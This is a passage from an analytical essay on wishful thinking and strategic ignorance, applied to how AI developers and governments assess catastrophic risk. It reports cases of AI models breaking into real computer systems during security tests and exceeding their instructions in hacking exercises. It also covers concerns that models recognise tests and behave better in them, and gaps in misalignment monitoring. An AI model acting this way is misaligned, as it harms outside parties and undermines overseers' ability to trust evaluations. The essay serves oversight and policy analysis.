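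Campbell and Kay's results may have other explanations. Readers who see a forecast paired with a carbon tax might suspect that its source has a political agenda and trust the forecast less. That inference may be reasonable, and it would involve no self-deception. People may also use their survey answers to protest a policy without changing what they privately expect. Paying participants for accuracy would discourage this, but researchers can't do that for forecasts of the temperature in 2100.

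Campbell and Kay also varied whether a remedy suited people's political values, not how much they personally stood to lose from it. A company that resists a pause may have ideological objections, but it mainly stands to lose money and its lead. Stoetzer and Zimmermann put participants' own money at stake, though only $20, and found no effect. The two experiments suggest that an objectionable remedy may influence beliefs more than a small financial stake does. Neither shows how beliefs respond when people could lose their career or company.

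Campbell and Kay called for larger samples, and attempts to extend their finding have partly supported it. In September 2020, researchers showed 438 Americans one of two minute-long videos about Covid-19. One video stressed government regulation as the way to deal with it, and the other stressed market competition. Both ended with the same expert forecasts for American deaths by the end of the year: 280,000 if people followed public health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. Participants then gave their own estimates for the two scenarios.

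After the market video, conservatives gave higher estimates only for the scenario in which people followed the guidelines, while strong supporters of free markets gave higher estimates only for the scenario in which people ignored them. The researchers had predicted both effects without limiting either to one scenario, so about half of what they expected appeared. They had also excluded more than a quarter of the 611 people they recruited, for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. The result fits solution aversion, but chance could have produced such an inconsistent pattern.

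Attempts to persuade people by presenting climate change in more congenial terms have done worse. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, covers a well-known claim that conservatives become greener when environmental appeals are based on conservative values. A 2026 replication, with its plan registered in advance, did not find the effect in two studies. In another American experiment, messages that presented climate action as an economic opportunity or a matter of national security did little or nothing to change beliefs when participants also read a message denying climate change. Neither experiment tested solution aversion directly, but both give reason to doubt that reading once about a friendlier remedy would change beliefs by as much as 33 percentage points outside the laboratory.

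### Nobody has run the experiment on AI

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied what people stand to gain or lose from AI and then measured how dangerous they think it is. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans, but they varied what participants read rather than participants' stake in AI. People who read that AI is good for the environment became more optimistic about its environmental effects and less supportive of regulation.

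Surveys compare people whose stakes already differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, grouped as safety researchers, academics and people in industry. If people in industry gave a lower P(doom) (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), their salaries might have influenced them, but people who think the risk is low are also more willing to take industry jobs. Hedrih (2026), in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, describes a survey in which women rated AI as riskier than men did, partly because they were more exposed to its risks. The people with more to lose saw more danger, as they should if they were judging accurately, whereas they would have seen less if dread had led them to deny the risk.

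Researchers could fairly easily design an experiment that gives participants shares in either an AI company or an unrelated one, then shows everyone the same safety report. They could also repeat Campbell and Kay's study with AI engineers, pairing the same warning with either a pause or a research grant as the proposed response. But a mild threat to a few hundred engineers' plans creates much less pressure than running a company with billions invested, so even a clear result would need support from evidence about the companies themselves.

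### How large is the distortion?

The effect sizes are hard to compare because the experimenters measured different things. Engelmann and colleagues warn that their own figures depend heavily on the setting and should not be used to predict particular cases. By a rough conversion, the odds of a correct answer in their first four experiments were about 3.6 to 1 for harmless patterns and 2.3 to 1 for threatening ones, which differ by a factor of 1.5.

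If wishful thinking reduced the odds that one of the five actors assigns to danger by the same factor, an honest estimate of *p* = 0.10 would fall to 0.067. That is still above 0.04, the level below which safety effort is not worthwhile for the group. Pushing the estimate below 0.04 would require reducing the odds by a factor of almost 2.7. But an actor with an honest estimate of 0.05 would come to believe 0.033 and sincerely conclude that the effort was a waste. A distortion of the size found in the laboratory is therefore enough to change the minds of people who were already close to the threshold, but not to make seriously alarmed people indifferent.

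Beliefs have shifted most reliably when the evidence was ambiguous and when the truth would have frightened people or hurt their opinion of themselves. The prospect of a modest gain has usually not been enough to shift them. Most of Engelmann and colleagues' participants were wishful to some extent, but some consistently leaned the other way and saw threats that were not there.

An AI executive may hold a stake for a decade, while a participant in an experiment holds one for about an hour. The extra time could correct the executive's beliefs, as it does for people who regularly find out that they were wrong. Engelmann and colleagues gave participants little or no feedback, and wishful thinking generally persisted through dozens of rounds. In their third experiment, it was stronger in the later rounds. Developers get feedback on many everyday failures of their models, but not on catastrophes.

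## How does choosing not to know work as an excuse?

People who practise strategic ignorance avoid seeing the evidence, whereas participants in the experiments on wishful thinking saw it and misread it. Economists mostly study strategic ignorance with a small game that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) introduced in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

### A game with a hidden payoff

A chooser picks between two options, A and B, which pay money to both the chooser and an anonymous recipient. A always pays the chooser a dollar more than B. It is equally likely to pay the recipient less than B, in which case the two players' interests conflict, or more, in which case they agree.

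| Option | Chooser gets | Recipient gets if interests conflict | Recipient gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline version, choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74 percent picked B, giving up a dollar so that the recipient, a stranger, would get four more. In the other version, choosers did not know whether their interests conflicted with the recipient's, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these choosers, 44 percent never clicked, and 86 percent of those who never clicked took A. Among all choosers in this version whose interests did conflict with the recipient's, 37 percent picked B, half the baseline share.

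Anyone willing to pay a dollar to help a stranger should click. A chooser who clicks and then picks the better option for the recipient guarantees the recipient $5 and gives up only 50 cents on average, because half the time the same option is best for both. If the chooser doesn't click, the recipient gets $3 on average under either option, so the chooser has no reason to pick B. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people in the baseline were fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Recipients never learned whether the chooser had clicked, which suggests that choosers cared about how they appeared to themselves.

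Clicking takes a little effort, though, and people often judge harmful inaction more leniently than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both differences between finding out and not finding out by giving choosers two folders, only one of which showed the recipient's payoffs. Choosers had to open one or the other, and the experimenters could not tell who had opened which. Even so, 53 percent opened the folder without the payoffs. When interests conflicted, fair choices fell from 78 percent in the baseline to 22 percent. The experiment had only 54 participants, half of them recipients, so these percentages are based on very few people.

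### How common is it?

Later experiments have repeated this finding many times. Vu and colleagues pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this kind. They found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points more common when the experimenters gave everyone the information. In *Reluctant altruism*, Vu and Molho describe a study of 7,978 people in 20 countries, where this gap averaged 20 percentage points.

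Ignorance rates vary widely around the average. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates from 16 to 73 percent, with a median of 44, across 14 of the articles in the meta-analysis. Some of this variation makes sense, since people look less when information costs more or when they are short of time. But small changes to the screen can matter as much as moral considerations. Putting the decision to look and the choice between A and B on separate screens substantially reduced ignorance in one experiment but made almost no difference in another. In pilot studies, researchers have also found that slight rewording changes how many people look.

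Whether people stay ignorant depends most on what happens if they do nothing. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45 percent stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25 percent when they had to click either way, and only 3 percent when they had to click to avoid learning them.

Grossman and Hua also list experiments that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants, some involving donations and some based on trust. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* suggests why one such experiment found no effect. When dividing money in a game, most people think they ought to share, but the norm against taking the largest bribe on offer may be weaker, and people who feel no obligation don't need an excuse. Similarly, a company might not need an excuse if its industry expects little safety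 effort.

### Why deliberate ignorance still protects self-image

It is odd that this excuse works at all, because people who refuse to look know that they refused. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, the working version of *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), explain it with a model of self-signalling. People in the model can't observe their own motives directly, so they judge their character from their choices, as an outsider would. Their satisfaction is

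*U* = *a*(*θW* − *c*) − *kI* + *μE*[*θ*]

*a* is 1 if the person helps and 0 if not, *c* is what they give up by helping, and *W* is the good it does, which may be zero. *θ* is how much they care about others. If they look (*I* = 1), they give up *k* to get the information. The last term is their self-image, which is how caring their choices make them seem, *E*[*θ*], times how much that matters to them, *μ*. The population also includes some purely selfish people, who care about neither others nor their self-image. Some of them look out of curiosity when information is free.

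Suppose, using invented numbers, that helping lowers a person's payoff by 20, checking whether help is needed doesn't lower it, and there is an even chance that help is needed. One person would get 12.5 units of satisfaction from doing good. Their self-image is worth 8 if they check and help, and 5 if they check and find that no help is needed, which is less flattering because curious selfish people also check. It is worth 3 if they don't check, and 0 if they check, see that help is needed and refuse, because only purely selfish people do that.

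This person would help if they knew help was needed, since 12.5 + 8 − 20 = 0.5, which is better than 0. Looking therefore gives them 0.5 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 2.75. Not looking gives them 3, so they don't look. They can truthfully tell themselves that they would have helped if they had known. Choosing ignorance does hurt their self-image, but much less than knowingly refusing would, because plenty of moderately decent people also choose not to look.

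Someone who would get 15 units of satisfaction from doing good is better off looking. Helping would leave them with 3, so looking is worth an average of 4. People who would get more than about 13 units look, and those who would get less don't, except for selfish people who are curious. When experimenters tell everyone the payoffs, the informed group includes both kinds of people, so those who choose to look should be more generous on average than those who are told.

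Vu and Molho report that, in the meta-analysis, people who chose to learn the consequences were more generous than people who were simply told them. This pattern is hard to see in the early experiments. When interests conflicted, 75 percent of those who clicked to find out in Dana and colleagues' experiment chose B, the generous option, compared with 74 percent in the baseline. In Larson and Capra's experiment, 40 percent of the very small group who looked chose it. The pattern also doesn't prove that people were protecting their self-image. Selfish people might not look because they have no use for the information, which would also make those who do look a more generous group.

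Grossman and van der Weele ran two experiments that separate these explanations better. In Santa Barbara, some choosers could look at the information before they chose. Others first had to say what they would do in each case, and could look only afterwards. If people wanted the information in order to choose well, more of them would look before choosing than after. Instead, 54 percent of the first group stayed ignorant, compared with 26 percent of the second. Once people had committed, ignorance no longer protected them from a hard choice, and most were curious enough to look.

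In Frankfurt, staying ignorant cost choosers €0.50, and 12 percent paid it, which laziness can't easily explain. But 12 percent was about four people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 28 percent. In one version, recipients rated selfish choosers and thought better of those who had chosen not to know than of those who had taken A knowing it did harm.

People may also avoid information to stop themselves from behaving badly later. *Strategic ignorance as a self-disciplining device*, a 2000 paper by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti that Grossman and van der Weele cite, applies to people whose preferences change over time. For example, an ex-smoker might prefer not to learn that cigarettes are less dangerous than they think, in case the news leads them to start again. Grossman and Hua describe a generous version, which they call rare and fragile, in which people avoid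 learning their own payoffs so that they won't be tempted to act selfishly. An AI company's board could do something similar by fixing its safety requirements before anyone has calculated how much revenue those requirements will cost.

### Excuse or inattention?

People who don't click may be confused, bored or in a hurry. Their selfish choice afterwards reveals little about why they didn't look, because someone who doesn't know the recipient's payoffs has no reason to choose B. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) tried to measure how much of the avoidance is excuse-seeking. They kept the game the same for half of their choosers. For the others, they gave the chooser's payoff to a third person, so there was nothing selfish to excuse.

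In three online studies, 65 to 72 percent of participants avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 52 to 55 percent avoided it when their money was not at stake. Among students at the University of Pennsylvania, the figures were 62 and 41 percent. The desire to protect one's image therefore explained at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance. Exley and Kessler also tested a version in which the players' interests never conflicted, so participants had nothing to excuse. Making them say explicitly whether they wanted to know still reduced avoidance from 47 to 25 percent. So Grossman's default effects need not reflect excuse-seeking either.

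In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had the same people make several kinds of decision over ten days. When their own money was at stake, 22.5 percent did not look. The share was 20.4 percent when they were dividing money between two charities and had nothing to gain, and 13.5 percent when one option was better for one charity and made no difference to the other.

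About 21 percent of those who avoided the information when their own money was at stake behaved as excuse-seeking predicts. They looked at the information in the other situations, and they chose generously when they knew the payoffs but selfishly when they could avoid knowing. One third avoided the information in every situation, which suggests inattention. Another 19 percent avoided it only when somebody had to lose out, so they may have disliked hard trade-offs. The 21 percent may be too low, since some consistently selfish people also avoided the information only when their own money was at stake, perhaps to feel better about their choices. Many participants also dropped out, and they tended to be less generous and less conscientious.

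Vu and colleagues interpret their meta-analysis as consistent with excuse-seeking, but tho Pesch and colleagues consider that conclusion premature. Excuse-seeking seems to be real but less common than the headline figures imply. It accounts for 13 to 21% of choosers in Exley and Kessler's studies and about 5% in tho Pesch and colleagues' study. The people who fitted the pattern were moderately generous. The self-signalling model predicts this, because very generous people want to know and very selfish people don't need an excuse.

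### From one dollar to an organisation

Choosers in the game who don't click still know there is an even chance that A will hurt the recipient, so their ignorance doesn't give them a false belief. Their only excuse is that they weren't sure. A sincere free-rider has to believe that little effort is needed, and avoiding information can help them keep that belief but can't create it.

In the five-actor example, suppose one actor puts the probability of danger, *p*, at 0.03, where safety effort looks like a waste for everyone. It could run a free test with a one-in-four chance of a worrying result, which would raise *p* to 0.12. A reassuring result would lower *p* to zero. At 0.12, the effort would cost the actor 2 and return only 1.2 to it, but would return 6 to the group. The actor could therefore learn from the test that it ought to make a sacrifice, but never that acting would be profitable.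 If it skips the test, its estimate of 0.03 remains an honest reading of the evidence it has, and the group loses an expected gain of 1.

Even a selfish actor would want a conclusive test, because if it showed that the system was dangerous, the actor would give up 2 by making the effort and gain 10. Strategic ignorance should be most tempting when a test could cause concern without showing whether the system is dangerous.

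The size of the sacrifice probably matters in organisations too. *Inconvenient Truths* (Van der Weele, 2014) varied how much the fair option cost the chooser and how much it helped the recipient. Participants chose ignorance more often when fairness cost them more, but the size of the benefit to the recipient had little effect. If developers behave the same way, they will investigate risks less as safety becomes more expensive, and the danger to millions of other people will do little to make them investigate more.

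A serious safety test also takes far more money and time than a click. In Frankfurt, charging €0.50 for information more than doubled the ignorance rate. So a company that skips a test may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that it wasn't worth the money. Before calling this strategic ignorance, we would want to know whether the company pays for equally expensive tests whose results can't oblige it to act.

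Companies don't have a self-image to protect in the way a person does, although their executives and engineers do. Deciding as a group doesn't necessarily remove the temptation to stay ignorant. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* reports a climate experiment in which selfish choices were more common when the harm to others was initially hidden, whether people decided alone or voted. Spiekermann argues that groups make it easier to keep a convenient belief, because colleagues who share it won't challenge it. But executives can also have good reasons not to know everything. Grossman and van der Weele cite work in which managers stay uninformed so that their subordinates have real authority, and therefore a reason to investigate properly.

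An organisation may have a legal reason to avoid finding something out, because it may later have to account for what it knew. Top executives of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, argued at trial that they had not known about any fraud. According to Grossman and van der Weele, they had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounts. An executive who gives such an order could be a sincere free-rider if they really don't know, but not if they do know and want to avoid a written record.

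Organisations may also have a duty to find out. Spiekermann argues that everyone has a moral duty to seek information when it is easy to get and would help them act better. Nobody could enforce that duty in the game, but a regulator, a contract or a company's own policy can make it an explicit requirement, so that skipping the test is itself a breach.

Grossman and van der Weele's model has a second equilibrium in which refusing to look damages a person's image more than knowingly refusing to help. In that equilibrium, nobody who cares about their image chooses ignorance when information is easy to get. Which equilibrium applies depends on what people infer from a refusal to look, so skipping the same test could look like an ordinary business decision at one company and an admission of guilt at another.

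## Do AI developers and governments avoid learning how dangerous their systems are?

In the laboratory game, choosers can avoid one fact by not clicking a button. A frontier developer has many more ways to stay ignorant. It can skip a test, run it late or weakly, define the danger so narrowly that worrying results don't count, keep outsiders away, or never write the results down. Companies did something like each of these in 2025 and 2026. They also had ordinary reasons, such as cost, speed and immature methods, and none of the cases below includes evidence that anyone feared what they would find.

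### Five ways to know less

The simplest way for a developer to avoid learning that its system is dangerous is not to test it. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts compared nine developers and noted a lack of data from xAI, which makes the Grok models, on whether its models could automate AI research. Such automation might make AI improve faster than anyone could check it. xAI may have tested for this privately. The panel also saw no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so any safety staff it has may have worked on other dangers first, although xAI decides how many to hire.

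A test can also come too late to affect a decision. The same panel advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says the current standard is to assess a single model at its public release, and considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising. By the time a model is released, the developer's staff may have used it for months. However, engineers learn what a model can do partly by using it.

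In February 2026 Anthropic used a weak test to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model already scored near the top on most of the relevant tests, so the company based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, among other evidence, suggested that the model could not automate research.

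The missing answer was a convenient mistake, but the shortage of hard tests probably wasn't deliberate. METR, which had no product to protect, had the same problem in June. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Narrow definitions let a developer see a result without treating it as a warning. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three security tests, after a mistake in an outside partner's setup connected them to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later retreated from the letter. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving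 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The letter's explanation suited Anthropic better, because a company can correct a setting more easily than a model's character. But Anthropic may also have written the letter before studying the incidents in depth.

Keeping outsiders away mainly limits what the public knows, but it can leave the company ignorant too. Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its tests, but it discovered a fourth, from January, only while collecting files to show METR, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic has since promised to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects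 that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will.

Outside evaluators who get more access to a developer's data cannot always publish what they learn. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and if it is true, the redactions serve safety as well as profit.

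Unrecorded results leave little trace, so the closest documented cases involve late publication. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published an account of its safety tests about three weeks later. It told reporters that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. Google's staff knew the results during the delay, but the public did not.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

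Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports this claim by arguing that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about will do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It adds that monitoring and security would probably prevent most remaining problems from becoming catastrophes. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and so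 behave better in tests than elsewhere.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

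The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their doubt about the methods matters because a weak test can lead to a sincere false belief. In the five-actor example, safety effort is worthwhile for the group when the probability of danger, *p*, is above 0.04. Suppose an actor initially puts *p* at 0.10 and runs a test that never gives a false alarm but misses some dangerous systems. The table shows the value the actor should assign to *p* if the test finds no danger.

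| Share of dangerous systems the test catches | *p* after a reassuring result | Is effort still worthwhile for the group? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.011 | No |
| 50% | 0.053 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.082 | Yes |

An actor that runs the 50 percent test but treats it like the 90 percent test will sincerely conclude that effort is a waste. It knows the result and ignores only how little that result means. Avoiding research into how often a test fails could therefore be as useful to a free-rider as avoiding the test.

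In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that the true figure might well exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it knew the figure was close to 2, so the public wording can't be a case of ignorance, though it may have left readers too confident.

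### How nine developers compare

For the safety index, seven experts graded each company on evidence available by 3 June 2026, using published documents and a company survey. The table includes the grades most closely related to finding out about danger and reporting it, from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
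| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The three companies with the best grades for risk assessment also make some of the most capable models. If fear of expensive findings were the main influence on how much companies test, these three might test least, because a delay would lose them the most revenue. However, they also have more money for tests, attract more scrutiny and build systems that are more likely to be dangerous. A company well behind them could reasonably think it can learn enough from someone else's tests of a stronger model. The grades also depend partly on what companies disclose, so a company that tests thoroughly but discloses nothing would look much like one that doesn't test.

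### When the law makes knowledge expensive

The law can make it cheaper for a company not to find out whether its system is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs a company 1 and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a hazard. If it does, the company must report the hazard and spend 50 on repairs and delay, so testing has an expected cost of 6. If the company doesn't test, an existing hazard has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident, for which the company would pay 100, so not testing has an expected cost of 2. If an accident would also cost other people 1,000, not testing saves the company an expected 4 and costs those people an expected 20.

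American chemicals law once created incentives of this kind. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies had to tell the government if they learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but they did not generally have to test a new chemical before selling it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that only about 15 percent of companies' notices for new chemicals included health or safety data. Tests could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had a reason to skip them even if they expected the results to show a chemical was safe. Congress strengthened the law in 2016.

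California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is the main American law on catastrophic risks from AI, and it stops large frontier developers from openly ignoring those risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally.

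But each developer writes its own framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company that promises few tests will therefore have few results to summarise and few commitments it could break. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis for the Assembly, but the enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

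The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident also favours companies that don't look for incidents. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and one that never searches its records may never discover any. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so such a deadline would have started running seven months after the event.

Other parts of SB 53 make it less risky for developers to learn how dangerous their systems are. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to bring out deception, the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident, so looking for deception doesn't add to what it must report. Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. The law also excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere free-rider's false statement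 would be in good faith but might not be reasonable.

The European Union's AI Act deals with missing tests more directly. Article 55, as reproduced by DATUREX, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for dangers on a large scale, to evaluate those models, conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and report serious incidents. Skipping the tests is therefore a breach in itself, so a developer gains less by not doing them, though it can still do them badly. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice or, in the wording reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, show that they comply by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

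### What governments ask their own testers to study

Governments can stay ignorant by not asking companies for information or by narrowing what their own experts study. The United States did some of both in 2025. In January, President Trump revoked an order requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

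The centre nevertheless kept the task of testing whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also took on assessing foreign models, where unfavourable findings would be useful to American companies. A government could have made the same changes because it expected little from the rest of the old programme, without wanting to avoid learning about the dangers.

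Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. The institute still studies the gravest dangers and has a large budget, about £66 million a year. It has also continued to publish unwelcome findings. In August 2026 it reported that the model Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a hacking exercise, affecting real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so a misconfiguration could not explain the model's behaviour.

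The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. This protects outsiders, but it also removes the condition under which the testers saw the behaviour, so the institute may learn less, though for a responsible reason.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that more countries have set up such bodies, which suggests that governments in general do want to know how dangerous AI systems are.

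### Developers that publish bad news about themselves

Several companies have looked for danger and announced what they found. After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company reported no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic could have stopped after the first search, so its decision to continue is good evidence against deliberate ignorance. However, it used one of its own models to check the behaviour of others.

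In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

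Mowshowitz reports in *AI #181* that OpenAI classified its own Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. In August, after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI also said it would slow development, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

Some of this news would have come out anyway, since Hugging Face and the British institute had their own evidence. Publishing a frightening result can also make a product seem powerful. Neither point explains why Anthropic would publicise a broken filter, which makes the company look careless without making its models look more impressive.

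Developers should also be less tempted by strategic ignorance when a bad result has milder consequences for them. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause in February 2026, and its most alarming disclosures came after that. Astra was still on course for a wide release despite its rating. This timing matches what the theory predicts, but models also became much more capable during those months, so the companies had more to find.

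## How can a developer that admits the danger still excuse doing less?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, and all three companies are still building more capable models. In October 2026 Anthropic repeated the warning to prospective investors, citing "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have to tell investors about risks, so some of this is legal caution. But *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages were about risks, and Anthropic presented the share sale as a step toward reducing the danger.

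In two essays from the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives reasons for continuing to develop AI that don't depend on the risk being low: someone worse would build it anyway, careful developers can make it safe, and a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. These beliefs are good reasons if true, but they also suit a company that wants to continue.

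### "Someone else would build it"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the strongest version of this argument, a careful company that quits loses its engineers, customers and investors to its rivals. They build the dangerous system at about the same time but test it less, so the company's sacrifice leaves the world slightly worse off.

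Even if every step is true, the argument justifies only keeping ahead of a less careful rival, which may not require going as fast as possible. It also depends on who would take the developer's place. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did as well as Anthropic on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index. Häggström doubts that China's leaders are more eager than American ones to destroy the world.

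An example with invented numbers shows how "others would do it anyway" can be true for each developer but false for all of them together. Suppose five developers can each build a system that earns its builder 10. If anyone builds it, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each of the five loses 100, and additional builders don't increase the risk. A developer that expects the others to build will build too, because holding back would forfeit the 10 without reducing the risk. If all five reason this way, each gains 10 but has an expected loss of 20, whereas if all five held back, none would gain or lose anything.

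One developer's restraint makes a difference only if the other four also hold back. The table shows how a selfish developer's choice depends on its opinion of its rivals, assuming they decide independently.

| Chance that each rival holds back | Chance that all four do | Expected loss to the developer from building | Gain from building | Selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 13.1 | 10 | Hold back |
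| 80% | 41% | 8.2 | 10 | Build |
| 50% | 6% | 1.3 | 10 | Build |

The choice flips at about 84 percent, so a slightly lower opinion of its rivals is enough for a developer to conclude that it should build. If the rivals think the same way about it, they will all build and confirm their low opinions of each other.

The excuse is much weaker for a developer that cares about other people. Suppose the catastrophe would also do 1,500 of harm to outsiders, bringing the total to 2,000. A developer that built alone would then cause 400 of expected harm for a gain of 10. If it counted all of this harm, it should hold back unless it was more than 97.5 percent sure that somebody else would build.

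### Mice, money and other people's choices

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, created a similar situation with 252 people, mostly students, in a concert hall in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group's eight mice would all die if even one member took the money.

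Of those who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups. At least one person in every group took it, so all the groups' mice died. They were surplus laboratory mice that would have been gassed without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9 percent would have had eight mice killed for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone.

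People in groups also estimated how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, which was the only case in which their choice mattered. Those who gave lower estimates were much more likely to have taken the money. They gave the estimates after choosing, so some may have taken the money first and then told themselves that it made no difference. Even so, many people overestimated their influence. About half put the chance that their choice mattered above 10 percent, when it was actually about 0.2 percent, given that 58.6 percent of people took the money.

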